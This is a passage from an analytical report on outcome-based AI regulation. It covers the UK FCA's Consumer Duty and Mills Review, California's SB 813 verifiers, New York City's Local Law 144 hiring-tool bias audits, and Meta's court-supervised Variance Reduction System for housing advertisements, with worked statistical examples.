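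The FCA cited its contact with industry, its testing services and a 2024 document on how its rules apply to AI. This is reasonable evidence that the FCA has not been idle, but it only partly answers the Committee's concern. Testing services and meetings with industry give the FCA information about firms that come forward, but not about whether customers are losing money at a firm that has never applied to a sandbox.

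### What the regulators have published since

Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the FCA, led the main review of the framework, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). It looks ahead to 2030 and beyond, when AI may initiate transactions and carry out decisions within limits that a customer or firm has agreed. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay unchanged, but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review found the framework broadly sound but signalled that it may come under increasing strain as AI systems act more independently.

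The review's more important criticism is of the FCA's firm-by-firm supervision. It concludes that this approach cannot continue, because many firms depend on the same AI and so share its failures (reported in Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026, *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*).

Outcome monitoring can miss a fault in a shared model if each firm checks only its own results. Suppose ten insurers use the same complaints model, each wrongly rejects 5% of complaints, and a supplier update raises this to 7%. If each insurer re-examines 200 rejections a month, the increase is only 1.3 standard errors, which an insurer could reasonably dismiss as chance. Across all 2,000 files, the same increase is about 4 standard errors, which is very hard to dismiss. A regulator that pooled the samples could spot the problem within a month, provided the insurers all counted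 errors in the same way. The Duty lets each firm decide how to count them, so pooling would require the FCA to standardise at least a few measures.

Another weakness is that the FCA's duties bind the firms it regulates, while people increasingly get financial information from general-purpose chatbots. The Consumer Duty does not currently protect someone who loses savings by following a general chatbot's suggestion. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that 80% of less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have turned to AI for help with their investments. Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools. The FCA has asked AI companies for clear disclaimers, and A&O Shearman expected it to review the limits of its remit within three to six months of the Mills Review.

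On 19 October 2026, the FCA published the guidance that the Committee had asked for. FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's supervision, contact with firms and testing schemes, and creates no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that it contains 20 short case studies, which the FCA calls "illustrative" and "non-exhaustive". The FCA met the Committee's deadline, but 20 illustrations may not amount to the comprehensive guidance that the Committee wanted.

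Some of the advice is about outcomes. National Law Review reports that the FCA wants firms to test and keep monitoring results across different kinds of customer. According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing good outcomes. It also warns against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable customers without proper testing.

Much of the rest is about process. The FCA tells firms to define who is accountable, set a risk appetite, establish routes for escalating problems, and formally approve each use of AI before launch. These steps are reasonable. Some firms launched tools before taking them and then had no clear way to raise or challenge the problems that emerged. But an assessor could easily turn most of these steps into a checklist. A regulator that declines to write prescriptive rules still has to answer firms that ask what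 to do in practice, and its answers tend to become steps to follow.

### Accountability and the human in the loop

Under the October guidance, human oversight should be "meaningful" and more than a box-ticking exercise. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had already questioned relying on a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

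That preference makes sense in finance. If an AI agent makes thousands of small payments an hour, a person who must approve each one will either stop the service from working or approve almost everything without reading it. An executive responsible for the whole system can decide where human review is worthwhile, for example by letting the agent handle routine payments, sending unusual ones to staff, and switching the agent off when losses pass a limit. She also has the budget and authority that a junior reviewer usually lacks.

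However, executives are mostly held accountable after the harm, so accountability prevents a loss only if the prospect of punishment changes what they do beforehand. The legal test is whether they took reasonable steps, which is easiest to prove with minutes, approvals and risk assessments. A regime that doesn't impose checklists on firms may therefore lead executives to create them to protect themselves.

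The accountable executive also controls much of the monitoring that could show she failed. At the insurer, the executive who would answer for wrong rejections may also decide whether to pay for the random sample. The FCA addresses this by treating a failure to monitor outcomes as a breach of the Duty. That helps only if the FCA checks how well firms monitor, so outside inspection is still necessary.

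Accountability and individual review also catch different errors. The executive may never hear about the customer with the burst pipe, but an employee who can read her claim file and overturn the model's decision can help her that day. The officials' argument is a good reason not to treat human approval as sufficient, but a much weaker reason to remove human review from decisions that are few, serious and hard to reverse.

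### Private regulators and California's verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose another way for a government to require outcomes without prescribing the means. The outcomes could be metrics, such as how often banks approve fraudulent transactions, or principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for driverless cars. The government would license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes, and every bank or car company would have to hire one. A private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples transactions and audits how the banks' AI performs. Hadfield and Clark, who were affiliated with OpenAI and Anthropic respectively at the time, expect competition to produce better tools for this than governments would build. Firms might shop for the most lenient regulator, so the design depends on a government that can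 measure outcomes well enough to withdraw a bad regulator's licence. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model won't work in all circumstances.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, resembles this proposal but lacks its main features. It requires a state agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026, which reproduces the signed text). Audits under the law assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer or deployer needs to comply with state law. The verifiers would therefore mainly check arrangements for managing risk rather than measured effects on people. Their methods could still include outcome measures, because applicants for designation must describe the benchmarks and metrics they propose to use, but the state sets no result that an AI system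 must achieve.

Hiring a verifier is also voluntary. The audited company may pay its verifier at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the findings. Companies have some incentive to take part, because an audit that meets a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, though it does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would also have created a commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That independence may prove useful, but unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposed private regulators, Californian verifiers do not have to achieve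 outcomes chosen by the government.

### The missing evidence on harm

No published evidence appears to show that the FCA's approach has reduced harm from AI, or that it has worked better or worse than AI-specific rules would have. The 20 case studies describe what some firms did, and the test of complaint letters found that consumers preferred one wording. Neither compares customers' losses with what they would have lost under a different regime. The Paypers reports that a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 86% of firms now use AI, which leaves few firms for a comparison group.

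The FCA could still learn a good deal by comparing the same insurers before and after they introduce a complaints model, with outside experts re-examining random samples. It has also said that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports would help it find problems, but it would also need to know how many decisions the systems made to work out how often harm occurs.

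Regulatory markets for AI remain a proposal, and SB 813 is too new to have had an effect. A Californian verifier's first annual report will come at least twelve months after the verifier is designated. The law requires the report to summarise the verifier's standards and methods, but not to count the harms its audits found or prevented.

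## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, an insurer picks the figures by which it judges its own results and can keep most of them private. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* gives employers much less choice about how to measure hiring software. An employer that uses certain tools to pick candidates must commission a yearly outcome audit, in which an independent auditor calculates a ratio defined by the city, and must publish the result. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the law was the first in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

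The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

### Which tools and jobs the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to give people a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under DCWP's rules, a tool meets the "substantially" test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other evidence.

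The law covers hiring and promotion but not pay or dismissal, as Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains. It protects people who have applied for a specific job, so it doesn't cover a tool that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply. The job must generally also be linked to an office in the city.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. This is stricter than the EU's rule, under which the vendor of a recruitment screener assesses itself. However, the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website and tell candidates that a tool will assess them and what characteristics it looks at. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative process, but Wright and colleagues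 note that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example when a candidate is disabled. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

### The impact ratio

The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

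Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1 for men and 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75 for women, which means a woman was three quarters as likely as a man to be selected.

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide who goes forward. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. The resulting ratios can differ a lot from what happens to applicants. In the invented example below, the employer interviews only the 180 people with the highest scores.

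| Cut-off applied to the same scores | Men (of 1,000) | Women (of 800) | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, as the audit requires | 540 (54%) | 360 (45%) | 0.83 |
| Top 180 scores, whom the employer interviews | 130 (13%) | 50 (6.25%) | 0.48 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.83, even though women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview. Employers set their own cut-offs, so a ratio taken at the median may not describe any actual decision. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Auditing the Audits*, after studying all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024.

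### Small groups and missing answers

A ratio doesn't show how many people it was calculated from. With 1,800 applicants, the gap between 30% and 22.5% is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it. If the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 80 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but the gap is little more than one standard error.

Ratios for very small groups are even less reliable. If the most selected racial group has a rate of 30% and the tool selects 5 of 20 applicants from another group, that group's ratio is 0.83. If the tool selects one person fewer, the ratio drops to 0.67. The city's rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but it leaves the public without information on how the smallest groups fare. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios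 were missing for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of data would help more than leaving these groups out.

Missing demographic data can distort the ratio even in a large sample. Suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 180 out of 1,000, or 18%, and their ratio 0.6. If they were all women the tool selected, the women's rate would be 38%, higher than the men's. In either case, the auditor would publish a ratio of 0.75 and the number of applicants left out.

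Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the real audits. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits lacked it for more applicants than they included. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios for which they could calculate bounds could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely because it puts all the applicants with missing data into one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had similar demographics to the rest, the figure was 28%, still high enough that a published ratio of 0.85 is not reassuring.

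### A required measurement with no required result

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure an outcome and publish it, but it is not an outcome standard because it sets no impact ratio that they must meet. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies if it posts the audit and sends the notices. Failing to post the audit breaks the law, even if the ratio is 0.95.

Readers usually compare the ratios with the *four-fifths* guideline of US employment law, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 0.75 in the example would be below this threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio above or below 0.8 is not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred.

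The ratio also can't show why women did worse. The tool may penalise career breaks that have no bearing on the job, or fewer of the women who applied may have had a licence that the job requires. The law doesn't require a ratio for the human recruiters the tool replaced, though the tool was an improvement if their ratio was 0.6.

These gaps affect what an auditor can conclude. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a *criterion audit*, modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside auditor checks evidence against criteria set in advance and gives an opinion. Its worked example is Local Law 144. Clear criteria would make auditors more consistent, but an audit using criteria taken from this law can only establish whether the employer measured and disclosed properly. A favourable opinion would not show that the software is fair, just as a clean financial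 audit does not show that a company is a good investment.

Some companies have claimed more than that. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

The rules also leave auditors a lot of latitude. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose the exclusion. Auditors also largely decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. When there is too little real data, they may use test data, which 16% of the audit reports did. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function,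 so the audit did not measure how the tool treats real people.

Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that contains very little evidence about its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues think the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same analyses. Auditors also calculate the ratios in different ways. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

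People who sell audit services see similar problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for the audit firm Eticas.ai to automate the law's tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper on the work, lists data reliability and the choice of metrics among the things other cities should handle better.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

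To learn what a job seeker would find, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites and job-board profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The students searched in October and November 2023. The researchers then checked their findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

They found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to candidates, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

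The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer leading internships, so it was not typical of the city. The researchers drew it from a list that deliberately included employers already known to have posted audits, so the 5% with an audit is probably higher than the share among comparable employers. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

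The data do not show whether the roughly 95% of these employers for which the researchers found no audit were breaking the law. An employer might have had no such tool, might still have been looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Most importantly, it might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and no outsider could check whether they were right.

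Whether the law covers an employer's use of a hiring tool can depend on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and experience 25%, the law applies. If another employer uses the same tool but gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, it owes neither an audit nor a notice. Applicants can't see these percentages and have no formal way to challenge them.

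Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. An investigator who finds no audit can't conclude that the employer broke the law, because the investigator doesn't know whether the law applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that show they comply, but can't calculate how many are breaking the law.

The weighting test also gives employers an incentive to overstate human oversight. An employer can avoid the law by stating that its recruiters give the interview the most weight, even if they rarely depart from the tool's ranking. As with the hospital's policy on reading scans, the stated policy may differ from what people do, but here the stated policy also determines whether anyone has to measure the results.

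### Why an employer might hide a bad result

Employers also have a reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency to sue. An employer fined the maximum for one violation a day would owe $547,500 after a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a discrimination case, and the chance of having to pay it has been small.

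Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that, before their study began, took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it. This is only their impression, but the discrepancy is consistent with employers publishing mostly good results.

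In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier study may come from counting audits instead of ratios. The 13 distinct reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and those ratios were spread randomly across reports, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one.

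### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It testified to the City Council that it had not received a significant number and would continue with an "education-first approach". The lack of complaints was not a reliable sign of compliance, because candidates could not recognise violations or report them easily.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

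DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving such things as the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public posting. Some companies may have had more than one of these violations, and nobody had fully investigated them, but the difference is too large to be explained by judgement alone. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

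The review covered 32 companies, all of which had already published an audit, so it gives no information about the much larger number of employers that had not published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the auditors had identified. As a result, employers that have posted nothing still face little enforcement. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of what DCWP refused matters more than their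 forecast.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

DCWP has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, and in September 2026 Levine announced a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale reports that DCWP has warned firms about harmful uses of algorithms and proposed a rule that would prevent them from escaping liability by blaming their technology. However, the large settlement of Levine's first ten months, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The new staff could make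 a big difference to Local Law 144, but only if DCWP uses them to look for employers that have not published bias audit results.

### The measure, the scope or the enforcement

The impact ratio has serious faults, but the law's scope and enforcement did more damage. If the city had perfected the formula in 2023 and changed nothing else, most of the employers in the Cornell study would still have posted nothing. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it, but it suggests how little of the market the measure reached.

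Better enforcement alone would not solve the problem either. An employer without an audit may tell an inspector that its recruiters give the tool little weight, and the inspector would then have to find out how they really decide. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest that the law cover any system that scores or ranks job seekers, whatever role the employer says it plays. They would also require employers to submit audits in a standard format to a common repository. Both changes would make missing audits visible, and they seem more urgent than a better ratio.

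The lack of a required result also contributed to employers' silence, since they face legal risk if they publish a bad ratio and get no protection for a good one. Wright and colleagues favour a minimum ratio, even a blunt one. Meta's court settlement over housing advertisements shows that a binding number is possible in principle, but with the law's present scope, a minimum would give employers below it another reason to declare themselves exempt. Employers could also game it by letting more women through the software's screening and rejecting them at the interview. A tool that picked applicants at random would also have a ratio close to 1.

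Defenders of the law can point to some effects. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Outsiders could examine 116 audits that would otherwise have stayed private or never existed, and the Comptroller's staff could find faults only because companies had published something to check. But it is unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the newer reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones.

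Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation there if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The amendments also require employers to tell employees that AI is in use, but they don't require a yearly published audit like New York's. Illinois employers are therefore liable for discriminatory results they may never have measured, whereas New York makes employers measure the results but does not require them to change anything in response.

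## Meta's court-supervised targets for housing advertisements

In 2022, the US government reached a settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The settlement went further than New York's hiring law by requiring a result. Meta had to keep a measured disparity within fixed limits for most housing advertisements, and a federal court could enforce the agreement.

The dispute began in August 2018, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing and housing advertising. After more than three years of negotiation, the Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed a proposed settlement the same day. Judge John Koeltl approved it on 27 June. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this was the federal government's first case challenging algorithmic bias under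 the Act.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) summarises allegations that Meta let advertisers include or exclude people using categories related to protected characteristics such as race and sex, that it offered a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, partly based on those characteristics, and that its delivery algorithm used the same characteristics to help choose who saw an advertisement.

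The allegation about delivery doesn't depend on bad intent by the advertiser. A landlord who asks Meta to advertise a flat to every adult in Chicago can't afford to reach them all, so Meta chooses among them by predicting who will respond. If its model predicts that men are more likely to click, more men will see the advertisement, even though the landlord didn't specify a sex.

Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Act applied to its conduct, and the settlement did not resolve that question. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act but trivial for a company of its size, so the requirement to change how it delivered ads mattered far more.

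### Measuring the gap

Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the *eligible audience* as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen an advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is everyone in that group who saw the housing advertisement at least once.

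The comparison uses impressions, meaning the number of times an advertisement appears to anyone. Meta weights each eligible person by how many advertisements they saw in those 30 days, so someone who scrolls for hours counts for more than someone who logs in once a week. It then calculates each group's share of those impressions and its share of the housing advertisement's impressions. The gap is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

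gap = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The settlement calls this gap "variance". It is the smallest fraction of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two sets of shares match, which is different from statistical variance.

Suppose the landlord's advertisement receives 2,000 impressions, with these invented shares:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference (points) |
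|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| Men | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Black | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 2 |

The gap by sex is (15 + 15) ÷ 2 = 15%, and the gap by race is (10 + 4 + 12 + 2) ÷ 2 = 14%. Meta would have to move 300 impressions from men to women to remove the gap by sex, or 100 to reduce it to 10%.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and zip code to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to the most probable group, using a threshold of 50%. To protect privacy, it works only with totals for each group and adds random noise to them, a technique known as differential privacy. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana,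 Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta has not disclosed how strong this privacy protection is or how many impressions pass between measurements.

Errors in estimating race can make the gap look smaller than it is. With only two groups, if the method mislabels 15% of each, the measured gap is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 70% of the true one. A true gap of 14% would then appear as 9.8%, just under a 10% limit.

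### Changing the bids

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction among those aimed at that person. The highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set a budget and leave the individual bids to Meta. VRS applies a multiplier to those bids, raising them for some viewers and lowering them for others.

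Suppose Meta bids $5 for the landlord, the quality score is 0.05 and a rival advertisement is worth 0.30 for every viewer. Meta's model estimates that one woman has a 4% chance of clicking and one man has a 6% chance. The landlord's advertisement is worth 0.25 for her and 0.35 for him, so it wins only the man's auction. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3 for her and 0.8 for him, the values become 0.31 and 0.29, and the advertisement wins only the woman's auction.

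The part of VRS that chooses the direction of the change receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest noisy measurement of the gap, but not the viewer's sex or race. It was trained on past data to choose the adjustment likely to shrink the gap. VRS repeats the measurement and adjustment while the advertisement runs.

### Agreeing on a number

The settlement had no numerical targets at first. If the two sides had failed to agree on any, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 and returned them to where they were before the lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported an agreement in a letter to the court on 9 January 2023. The table shows the percentage of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within each limit.

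| Limit on the gap | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Slightly lower targets applied to all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions. By the end of 2023, 90.2% of these advertisements had to be within the 10% limit for sex, and 80.1% within the 10% limit for race.

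The settlement set the result Meta had to achieve and left most of the engineering to Meta. It did not require Meta to change bids, and it allowed other ways of estimating race if they worked. It also included some prescriptive rules, such as ending the similar-audience tool for housing advertisements and training particular teams on the Act. A 2019 settlement with private groups had relied on limiting targeting options and modifying the same tool. Imana and colleagues report that a later outside audit still found demographic bias in the modified tool, which helps explain why the government wanted a limit on the result.

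Meta and the government chose the targets after months of meetings about how VRS was performing in tests. This made the targets realistic, but it had the drawback of basing them on what Meta's system could do rather than on how much disparity home seekers should have to accept.

### The reviewer and the court

Meta had to report its results every four months to an independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta paid Guidehouse's fees, but the government had to agree to the choice of firm, and neither side could propose one that had worked for either of them on the case. If Meta refused to hand over information that Guidehouse considered necessary, the court could settle the dispute.

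If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the failure and describe how it would fix it, but it faced no automatic penalty. After two consecutive misses, the government could start a formal dispute, give Meta at least 60 days to resolve it, and then ask the court to impose any remedy the law allows. Ten months or more could pass between the start of the first missed period and a request to the court.

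The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five reports by the reviewer, Guidehouse, from June 2023 to October 2024. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets in each of the first five periods, beginning with January to April 2023. In the third report, which covers the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse calculated that, for race, 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions were within the 10% limit, against a target of 80.1%, and 58.8% were within the 5% limit, against a target of 56.8%. Meta had reported the same percentages.

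These margins are narrow. They may mean that the targets were demanding, or that Meta tuned the system to do just enough.

Besides repeating Meta's arithmetic, Guidehouse assessed how Meta sampled the eligible audience and estimated race, and it created synthetic data to test the calculations. But Meta supplied the actual impression counts, already combined into totals and altered by privacy noise. Guidehouse did not run test advertisements, and it received no data on what advertisers paid. Its reports are therefore good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed measure correctly, but weaker evidence that the underlying counts were right.

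### An evaluation from outside

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help by buying advertisements. They ran two copies of each advertisement and declared only one as a housing advertisement, which activates VRS. Meta can reject undeclared housing advertisements, so the researchers used advertisements for a hair product, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

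The researchers aimed the advertisements at lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, divided equally by sex and between Black and White voters. The two copies used different lists so that they would not bid against each other. Meta doesn't report the race of people who see an advertisement, so the researchers drew Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. With six advertisements, two characteristics and three repetitions, they had 36 pairs.

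In all 18 race experiments, the gap was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. The gap by sex needed little correction because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 cases.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS copies. This weakens the result, because those copies were bound to look close to their own average. However, the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts, and 43% of the matched people were Black, compared with 42% in the estimated baseline. That makes it much more likely that VRS was working as intended.

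The copies with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. These are nearly the same finding, because a fixed budget that reaches 9.82% fewer people costs about 11% more per person. One likely reason is that VRS gives up auctions the advertisement would have won cheaply and enters more expensive ones. The landlord pays more without being told, because Meta does not report the adjustments to advertisers.

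The experiment was small and none of the advertisements was for a home, so its estimate of 10% could be quite inaccurate for the housing market. The lists also faced different competition from other advertisers, a difference that repetition reduces but doesn't remove.

### Meeting the target without helping people

The hair-product advertisement shows how narrowing a gap in delivery can reduce an advertisement's reach in both groups. Without VRS, Meta delivered it disproportionately to Black users and women. With VRS, fewer people in both groups saw it in four of six comparisons. Researchers use the term *levelling down* for reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, also warns that Meta could meet the targets this way. This warning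 may not be fully independent, because someone at Upturn had commented on the study by Imana and colleagues.

How much levelling down matters depends on what the advertisement offers. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women would see the landlord's advertisement without VRS, and 450 of each would see it with VRS. If the landlord chooses a tenant at random from the people who saw it, VRS raises the chance that a woman gets the flat from a third to a half, even though fewer women see the advertisement. The flat goes to someone in either case. But the settlement also covers advertisements for mortgages and home insurance, which many people can buy at once. With the same numbers, 50 fewer women would hear about such an offer, and nobody would benefit as a result.

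The measure also counts impressions instead of people. If a baseline is half men and half women, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the gap would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring how many individuals in each group see the advertisement.

A limit of 10 percentage points can also allow a severe disparity for a small group. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience's impressions and White users 60%. If Black users receive 2% of an advertisement's impressions and White users 70%, with other groups unchanged, the gap is exactly 10 percentage points and the advertisement passes, even though Black users received a sixth of their baseline share. New York's impact ratio for the same figures would be (2 ÷ 12) ÷ (70 ÷ 60), or about 0.14, far below the four-fifths guideline.

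Meta's targets also counted every advertisement equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024. If the 19% allowed to exceed the 10% race limit were the largest ones, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta's failures were mainly among large housing advertisements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that VRS would operate on all of them, and the higher targets for advertisements with over 1,000 impressions suggest that larger ones were easier to bring within the limits. But the published percentages do not rule out this possibility, and Guidehouse could have checked by splitting its results by advertisement size.

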